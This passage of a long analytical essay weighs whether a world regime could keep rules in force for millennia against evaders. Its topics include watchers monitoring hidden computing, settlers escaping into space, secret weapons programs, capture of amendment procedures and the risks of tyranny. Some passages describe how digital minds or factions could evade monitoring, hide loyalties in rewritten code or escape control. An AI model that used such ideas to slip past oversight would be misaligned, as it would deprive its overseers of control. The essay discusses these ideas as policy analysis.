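| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides increase their effort, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides are mostly finding different flaws. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that further effort by both sides helps the defender. If the defender always puts in three times as much effort as the attacker, the attacker's best result falls from 2.5 usable flaws to about 0.8. Greater effort by the defender therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it unless the defender finds every flaw.

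Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps along a border where the attacker can concentrate its troops, while a large one can hold the whole line. The pattern appears whenever the defender can cover every point of attack, fully covering a point is enough to hold it, and the attacker needs to break through at one of them.

Missile defense probably fails the first of these requirements. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, then on average 5 of 10 missiles get through, or 50 of 100. To keep the expected number that get through below one, the defender needs 7 interceptors per missile against 100 missiles and 10 per missile against 1,000. The cost of defense therefore rises faster than the cost of attack, and even a rich defender may be unable to launch enough interceptors,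 because they would get in each other's way.

Whether a regime can keep up with evaders depends mainly on whether the number of places it must cover stays fixed. The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws while the two sides search. A regime that stopped changing its own software could come close to meeting that assumption and might eventually repair every flaw. Monitoring hidden computing is different, because falling costs keep adding places where evaders could work. Suppose a watcher covers all 10 possible sites. If falling costs raise the number to 30 and the watcher's effort doesn't grow, evaders can choose among 20 unwatched sites. If the number of sites triples every year, the watcher's effort has to triple every year too. No economy has grown that fast for long, so the watcher would fall behind and could catch up only after costs stopped falling.

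If defenders and attackers use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because they can repair the ones attackers would have used. A regime therefore has a reason to make some of its watchers search for flaws the way evaders do, as well as to make its watchers different from one another.

Other researchers question how well the model applies to real defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the favorable result requires defenders to invest, which many companies don't. A world government might also neglect its defenses after a few peaceful centuries. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small loss of speed relative to attackers raises the risk as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can make up for this by adding layers of defense in proportion, and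 they can also slow everyone down by requiring approval for risky actions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to decide whether AI favors offense or defense overall, since the aim is to push the balance toward defense either way. That is reasonable advice for governments today, but judging whether a regime could last forever requires knowing which side wins in the end.

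### Two weapons programs that stayed hidden

Iraq's secret nuclear program is a real case of a state evading arms control. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect its declared nuclear sites. In the early 1980s, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, Iraq began secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center, where some of the secret work took place, but their job was to account for the material Iraq had declared, which was in order. They discovered the program only in 1991, about nine years after it began, when Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections.

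The Soviet biological weapons program lasted longer and was much larger. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention banning such weapons, which took effect in 1975 and had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons program, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

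If outsiders had a 20 percent chance of exposing these programs each year, Iraq's would have had a 13 percent chance of lasting nine years, and the Soviet one about a 4 percent chance of lasting from 1975 until the defection. The real yearly chance of exposure was probably lower. But these two cases are famous because they lasted so long, so we can learn little from them about how often inspections succeed. The record leaves out countries that inspections deterred and any programs that nobody has found.

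The Soviet case also suggests that large secrets can be much easier to keep than simple calculations imply. If an average of 20,000 people worked on the program for 14 years, there was one decisive defection in about 280,000 person-years. That rate, about 0.0004 percent per person per year, is more than a thousand times lower than the 0.5 percent used in the earlier whistleblowing example. Many of the staff knew only a small part of the program, and leaving the country was difficult.

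The institutions responded very differently. In 1997 the atomic agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to some undeclared places, and the right to take environmental samples. States can still decline to join. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Talks on permanent inspections under the biological weapons convention collapsed in 2001. The claim that watchers learn from failure therefore holds in the nuclear case but largely fails in the biological one, where the states concerned would not accept the remedy, though a dominant institution would not need their consent.

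However, outside events exposed both programs. Iraq's came to light after it lost a war, and the Soviet Union's after a scientist fled to a rival country. Under a world government, no foreign enemy could defeat a cheating province, and whistleblowers would have no foreign country to flee to. The government would therefore need a substitute, such as branches that compete to expose violations.

Past misses can also make watchers too suspicious. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The American government believed otherwise, partly because Iraq had fooled inspectors before. After the invasion, American investigators confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the program. A regime that tightened its rules after every miss might catch more evaders but also attack more innocent people.

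### Leaving the regime's reach

However well a regime watches Earth, it loses its monopoly if an independent group settles in space and grows strong enough to defend itself. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light years away, so signals take about 4.2 years each way, and a fleet traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years. Suppose a group there doubled in size every year, and the regime sent a fleet as soon as it saw the first sign of trouble. The group would have more than 46 years to grow before the fleet arrived, enough in principle to become 70 trillion times larger. In practice, it would use up the available material well before then and have time to prepare its defenses.

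Robin Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* considers how competition would affect settlers spreading outward. In the scenario Assadi takes from it, settlers who use resources for anything besides copying themselves and claiming more space gradually lose out to those who don't. The universe might eventually belong to beings whose main goal is to reproduce.

To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that stars are five light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of light speed, so each journey takes 50 years. One group launches new ships 50 years after reaching each star. Another spends 200 years at each star building a civilization it values before launching more. After 10,000 years, the hasty group is 500 light years from home and the patient one is 200. If each group keeps what it reaches first, the hasty one owns about 94 percent of the space they have settled. The patient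 settlers could be perfectly safe from attack and still end up with a small share, which is the objection Bostrom raised against safe enclaves.

Hanson's settlers compete because nobody coordinated them before they left. A regime that already controlled Earth could try to prevent this by forbidding departure. Launches would be easy to notice if they had to be large. Accelerating a one-ton ship to a tenth of light speed takes at least 125 terawatt-hours, about 0.4 percent of the world's yearly electricity. A one-gram probe needs a millionth of that, about what a dozen American homes use in a year. Nobody knows whether anything so small could build an industry on arrival. If it could, the regime would have to control launches throughout the solar system about as tightly as it controlled chips, for as long as any star remained unclaimed.

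*AGI and Lock-in* describes an alternative in which the regime sends its own settlers first. Each expedition would carry exact copies of the regime's goals, and error correction would preserve them during the journey. Colonies might still develop different habits while separated, so the founders would give them all the same procedure for settling disputes when they met. Once the regime held every accessible resource, a later escapee would have nowhere to grow. The paper also mentions a smaller version, in which a civilization that only wants to outlive Earth settles a few nearby stars and communicates between them with a delay of a few years. That version leaves most of space unclaimed, so every colony would also have to prevent departures.

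Sending loyal settlers first answers Hanson if the settlers stay loyal and nobody leaves before them. But each new colony is another place where control can fail. If 100 colonies each had an even chance of lasting a million years, and failed independently, there would be an even chance that at least one would fail within 10,000 years. The other 99 would probably preserve the regime, so settlement protects very well against extinction. However, they might be too late to stop the failed colony from sending out its own settlers, and one group of unrestrained settlers could be enough to restart the competition.

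Defenders of the dominance argument accept one exception, alien civilizations, which could be at least as strong as the regime when the two first met. Assadi credits Finnveden with the related point that competition returns as a problem whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Each side could keep its own order if technology made settled territory impossible to conquer, but no one can say how the regime would fare if invasion were feasible.

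*AGI and Lock-in* cites models in which we probably won't see another civilization for billions of years, even under optimistic assumptions about alien life. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space is expected to put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies permanently out of reach. An institution that controlled all the galaxies still within reach would then never meet an outsider again.

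## Decay, mistakes and the power to revise the rules

An institution that defeated every evader and never faced an outside challenger could still be enforcing bad rules, and its protections against enemies would also make those rules harder to correct. Errors can't be corrected if nobody can change the rules, but people who want to end the regime will try to capture any procedure for changing them.

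In 1787, in a passage quoted by Assadi, John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would last for thousands of years, and warned that if they began badly "they will never be able to return, unless it be by accident". The Constitution drafted that year barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amending that clause before then. Congress banned the imports from the first day it could. It could never have done so if the clause had been permanent and had an enforcer nobody could overrule.

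Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founders of a regime have a 10 percent chance of including a disastrous rule. If they freeze the rules on the first day, the regime carries that risk forever. If the rules stay open, people always find and repair disastrous rules, but each century there is a 1 percent chance that someone captures the amendment procedure and closes it for good. The risk of capture then passes 10 percent after about 1,050 years. A regime that stays open for two centuries, repairs nine in ten disastrous rules and then freezes has a total risk of only about 3 percent. These numbers favor revising the rules for a time and then freezing them, but they assume that rules that are harmless when frozen stay harmless, and over thousands of years conditions may change enough to make some of them disastrous.

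### Would a world government rot?

Hanson observes in *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias) that some systems improve with age while others decay, and he asks which kind a world government would be. Biospheres and industries with many different firms accumulate innovations, while software, legal codes, individual firms and empires seem to decay. He leaves the question open, but the answer depends partly on why the systems in the second group decay.

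Software decays as programmers add features and adapt it to new hardware, usually haphazardly. Parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, which makes every further change harder. Programmers can tidy the structure for a while, but they nearly always end up replacing a large system with a new one. Competition has little to do with this. AI programmers could remove most of the problem by rewriting the regime's software whenever it became tangled, but each rewrite would also be a chance to hide a secret loyalty in the code.

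Legal codes also become tangled, and rulers have occasionally simplified them, as the emperor Justinian did for Roman law. Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. AI lawyers might find every contradiction in a code overnight, but many exceptions exist because some group fought for them, and that group would lose something if they were removed. A world government would have to satisfy more of these groups than any country does, and better drafting would not make them agree.

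Firms are weaker evidence that institutions decay as they age. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, but they die no faster. Slow growth would hurt a regime without rivals only if it let evaders catch up.

The evidence from concentrated industries is more troubling, because a lack of competitors causes the stagnation there. Innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate an industry, and Hanson thinks strong regulation did similar damage to nuclear power. AI maintenance cannot supply a rival whose success would reveal a better method. A regime could make its provinces or design teams compete, but its officials would choose what to reward, so the competitors would improve mainly at things the officials already knew how to measure.

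Empires probably suffered from several of these problems at once. A premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries, which looks like decay, but survival data cannot show what caused the rise.

Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep a world government very simple and modular. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a thousand rules form 499,500. If the drafters divide the thousand into 100 groups of ten, and each group affects the others only through one agreed connection, they have to check 4,500 pairs of rules within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, which together are less than a fiftieth of the original number. That would make repairs much easier, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether the rules were worth keeping.

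### A competent government with a bad goal

A world government that worked badly would probably not last. In *Beware Competent World Govt* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson worries about one that works well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government that used futarchy to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might suppress every rival and let its culture drift toward extinction.

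The decline could be slow enough to bother nobody, and the government would meet its goal throughout. If each generation lasted 30 years and was 10 percent smaller than the last, a population of eight billion would fall below a thousand in about 4,500 years.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* (Overcoming Bias) gives a more general version of the worry. Hanson suggests that weak government left room for competition in the past, and that competition weeded out customs that harmed a society. Stronger government would make results depend more on the goals people gave it, so some places would do much better and others much worse. He expects this variety to be useful in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But the variety requires many places, some of which can fail while others continue. A single world government has one set of goals, and if those goals are bad, no other government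 is left to take over.

Hanson has also warned that a world government might commit collective suicide. On Overcoming Bias, he compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. One reader applied the yearly suicide rate for individuals, about 13 in 100,000, to a world government and found a 98.7 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate would have to be roughly 190 times lower.

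The rate for individuals is not evidence about governments, and other readers objected that governments have built-in delays. A destructive mood might have to last four years before it prevailed in a legislature. How much this delay helps depends on whether moods persist, which they tend to do. If each year carried an independent 1 percent chance of such a mood, the chance of four in a row would be one in a hundred million. But if each mood has a 50 percent chance of continuing for another year, about one in eight will last long enough, and the delay reduces the danger only eightfold.

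Another reader thought war between states was the greater danger and that a world government would remove it. The reply was that such a government would disarm the rival powers but arm the forces that enforced its orders. The dispute is partly about whether one well-armed government is more likely to destroy everyone than several are, which nobody has the data to settle.

### When no other country is left

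Tyranny is a more familiar way for a world government to go wrong, and people who study it disagree more about how great the danger is than about whether it exists. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian state could last. The main ones of the twentieth century did not, but he thought this might have been luck. The Soviet Union killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

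In highlights from his draft chapter, published on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that totalitarian states last only if each new leader is still committed to the system. A state with free and prosperous rivals must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, but what those leaders learn can weaken their commitment. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore considers world government the great political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the great technological danger. A global regime with ageless AI enforcers would combine the two.

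Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, calls the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, and its rough calculation in *Stable totalitarianism* gives less than 1 percent over about the next century. The figures are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 percent a century. Caplan also counts a tyranny that lasts a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours is thinking of many thousands of years or forever. Both estimates are guesses, and 80,000 Hours says its inputs are very uncertain.

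The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a wider case against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He supports open borders and free trade, and his main objection is that people could no longer escape bad government by moving. Migrants have more reason to study their options than voters do, because a migrant gets the country they choose, while a single vote almost never decides an election. Governments also copy what works elsewhere, and Somin thinks the new democracies of Spain and Portugal probably encouraged others in Latin America.

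He concedes that a world government might open internal borders, letting people move more freely between regions. They could then escape a regional policy, but not a global one.

Somin also doubts that a constitution could keep a world government limited. Central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially during crises. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that it becomes one within a century is 63 percent, not the 37 percent he gives, which is the chance that the democracy survives.

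A reader of Caplan's 2005 post suggested, as a reason for optimism, that a would-be despot leading a world government could not use a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. But a regime created to catch hidden digital minds would always have an enemy, and most people could not check how dangerous that enemy was.

Bostrom, whose argument about city-destroying weapons is a main reason for considering such a regime, accepts much of this. He says global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the government might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better system. He also thinks a world government might become sluggish or drift from the public interest, since it would be further from the people it ruled. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

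### The danger of leaving everything open

Leaving a system open to overthrow is risky too. At Somin's figure of a 1 percent chance of overthrow each year, a democracy would probably be gone within seventy years. Someone who wants democracy or a ban on torture to last for a million years therefore also wants some lock-in, though of a different kind from a dictator's. The objections above are good reasons to be careful about what to make permanent, but not to rule out permanence altogether.

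The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) argues that leaving technology unregulated will end in disaster. If technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper, and people can still use it to do harm, eventually any individual will be able to destroy the species. If eight billion people had that ability and each had a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year, there would be an average of eight attempts a year, and the chance of a year without one would be about 1 in 3,000. Defenses might develop alongside the weapons, but Huemer's conclusion assumes they won't keep up.

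Caplan distrusts arguments that begin with a looming catastrophe. In a post for Econlib (2008), he quotes his chapter's claim that history shows "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could lead people to accept a world government that turns out to be the greater threat.

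Poverty is a favorable example for inaction because growth reduces it while a government waits, whereas competition among minds that copy themselves would get worse. But nobody has observed that competition yet, so the case for acting early rests on a forecast, and Caplan recounts how often such forecasts have been used to justify terrible policies. Assadi also acknowledges that attempts to prevent an evolutionary future may fail or create serious risks of their own. 80,000 Hours accepts that global institutions may need strong enforcement powers, but says it does not know how to weigh that need against the danger of capture.

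Somin instead proposes voluntary agreement among the major powers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, without a world government. He argues that a few major powers can cooperate because each knows that its own cheating would probably make the agreement collapse. Such cooperation could work for digital minds while a few countries control the chips. It would be harder once dozens of countries could run such minds, and harder still if, unlike with ozone-damaging chemicals, one secret violation could give the violator a decisive lead.

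### Rules that a named procedure can change

A regime could allow its rules to change only through certain channels, such as a vote or a long period of supervised reflection. Political factions and arguments would still compete. In Assadi's terms, this is competition that someone set up for a purpose, so it need not lead to an evolutionary future.

Voting is difficult to protect when voters can copy themselves. Suppose a rule change needs two thirds of the votes and every digital mind has one vote. A lineage that started with 1 percent of the votes and doubled each year relative to everyone else would reach two thirds in less than eight years. The regime would have to limit copying to protect the vote, but the limit would last only as long as voters kept it. Giving each lineage one vote would remove the advantage of copying, but officials would then have to decide when a modified copy counted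 as a new lineage.

A faction may need to win only one vote to take control of the rules. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. The vote passed by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, after the government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. To guard against this, a regime could make the amendment procedure the hardest rule to change and require two votes thirty years apart. If each vote had an independent 1 percent chance of going badly wrong, both would go wrong in only 1 of 10,000 cases. But a faction that won the first vote might spend the next thirty years arranging to win the second. A higher threshold also makes bad rules harder to repeal. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 percent of voters can keep a disastrous rule in force.

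Under revision through reflection, judges would decide whether to change a rule after studying the proposal for as long as they needed. The judges could perhaps be AI systems restarted from an approved state, and making copies of an AI would not add votes. Someone would still choose what the judges heard, which is also a problem when judges interpret old rules. If a regime blocked arguments that might unsettle its judges, it would have ended revision through reflection without admitting it.

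### Expiry dates

The founders could instead make the regime end on a fixed date unless people renew it. Countries and companies could then compete to shape what replaced it, and even a population that had lost every other power would get a regular chance to end the regime.

Everyone would also know from the expiry date when to prepare. In the last years before it, a country that expected the limits to lapse would have a reason to stockpile chips, which would give its neighbors a reason to stockpile more. The regime's leaders might also refuse to leave. Hitler's enabling law was due to lapse after four years, but by then the Nazis controlled the parliament, which renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939.

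Real expiry dates also conflict with great durability. If people vote on renewal every 50 years, and the regime has a 95 percent chance of winning each vote, it has less than an even chance of lasting 700 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of losing each vote would have to be about 1 in 29,000, which is so low that the votes would hardly be a check on it.

Expiry may be more useful for individual rules. Each rule could lapse unless legislators renewed it, while the enforcer itself remained. This would clear away old exceptions and slow the decay that Hanson describes. But a group that wanted to weaken the regime could then delay a renewal instead of having to win a repeal. Legislators would need to exempt the few rules that would be dangerous to lose for even a month.

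### A regime with only a few prohibitions

A narrower regime might ban unlimited copying and weapons that could destroy a city, and leave everything else to national or local governments. A reader of Hanson's post on rot proposed something similar, with a central body that responds to threats to the whole planet, guarantees human rights and devolves nearly everything else. Countries could still compete over taxes, laws and ways of life. People could move between them and compare failed policies with successful ones, so this design meets more of Somin's objections than the others do.

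Competition would also still shape anything the regime did not ban. If the rules limited how many copies a mind could make, minds might compete by outsourcing their thinking, as in Bostrom's scenario of a rich society with nobody conscious in it. Officials would then have to accept the result or add another ban, and after enough bans the regime would no longer be narrow.

Crises could lead to the same result faster, as they have in federations. A short list of rules doesn't guarantee light enforcement, because a single ban on an easily made weapon could require as much surveillance as a long criminal code. Someone who wanted to turn the regime into a tyranny might leave the list alone and argue only about what enforcement requires.

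### Relying on defense instead

A strong and lasting defensive advantage would make a central enforcer unnecessary. Communities would still trade with and imitate each other, but nobody could conquer a neighbor that had chosen a less efficient way of life. Assadi describes how groups that expect such an advantage could compete hard until they were safe, then turn to what they actually value. He notes that this works only if people will give up present consumption for benefits far in the future. Years of hard competition might also change a group's values before it reaches safety.

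In a world of independent communities, no one could capture the whole world by capturing one office. If each of 100 communities had a 5 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, about five would be expected to do so. A single world government with the same risk would have a 5 percent chance of becoming a tyranny everywhere. The expected share of people living under tyranny is the same in both cases, but with separate communities, the other 95 or so would remain as examples and possible refuges.

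Those outside could do little more than set an example, though. Defenses that no army can cross also keep out rescuers, and the rulers inside might not let anyone leave. The design fails completely if someone discovers a weapon that favors attack, and no treaty would restrain the discoverer. Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favor attack or defense.

### Stopping change altogether

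A regime at the opposite extreme from these designs would halt technology, population growth and the revision of its rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in millions of years of stability on Earth partly because such a regime is possible, though they do not recommend it.

Stagnation would make many of a regime's tasks easier. Evaders would not gain cheaper chips or better algorithms, the regime could keep using one tested design of enforcer, and judges would face fewer questions the founders had never considered. After ten thousand years of nearly identical days, the regime's record would also be a better guide to the next day than it could be in a changing world.

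All countries would have to stop growing at the same time. If some stopped while rivals kept growing by 2 percent a year, the rivals' economies would grow tenfold relative to theirs in about 116 years. Assadi points out that such a gap could make world conquest possible. The regime would therefore need to be dominant before it could safely stop growing.

Technological stagnation would also strengthen competitive selection if any competition survived. Suppose a practice gives its followers a 0.1 percent advantage in growth each year. If technological change reverses that advantage every fifty years, the practice gains only about 5 percent on its rivals before the reversal. Without such changes, a practice that began with one follower in a million would catch up with the rest in less than 14,000 years. Assadi warns that a set of practices could then stay dominant indefinitely. Freezing technology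 without controlling competition could therefore produce the evolutionary future that the regime was meant to prevent.

Its inhabitants would give up all future cures and discoveries, and probably the chance to learn that their founders had been wrong about something important. If they never left Earth, their civilization would end when the planet became uninhabitable. They might also become less able to survive surprises. Hanson suggests that species adapted to stable environments slowly rot, while the few that adapt to changing ones stay flexible. A society that had not solved a new problem for a million years might have lost the ability to do so. It could keep a few researchers in reserve with permission to restart science in an emergency, but then whoever had the power to declare an emergency could restart science.
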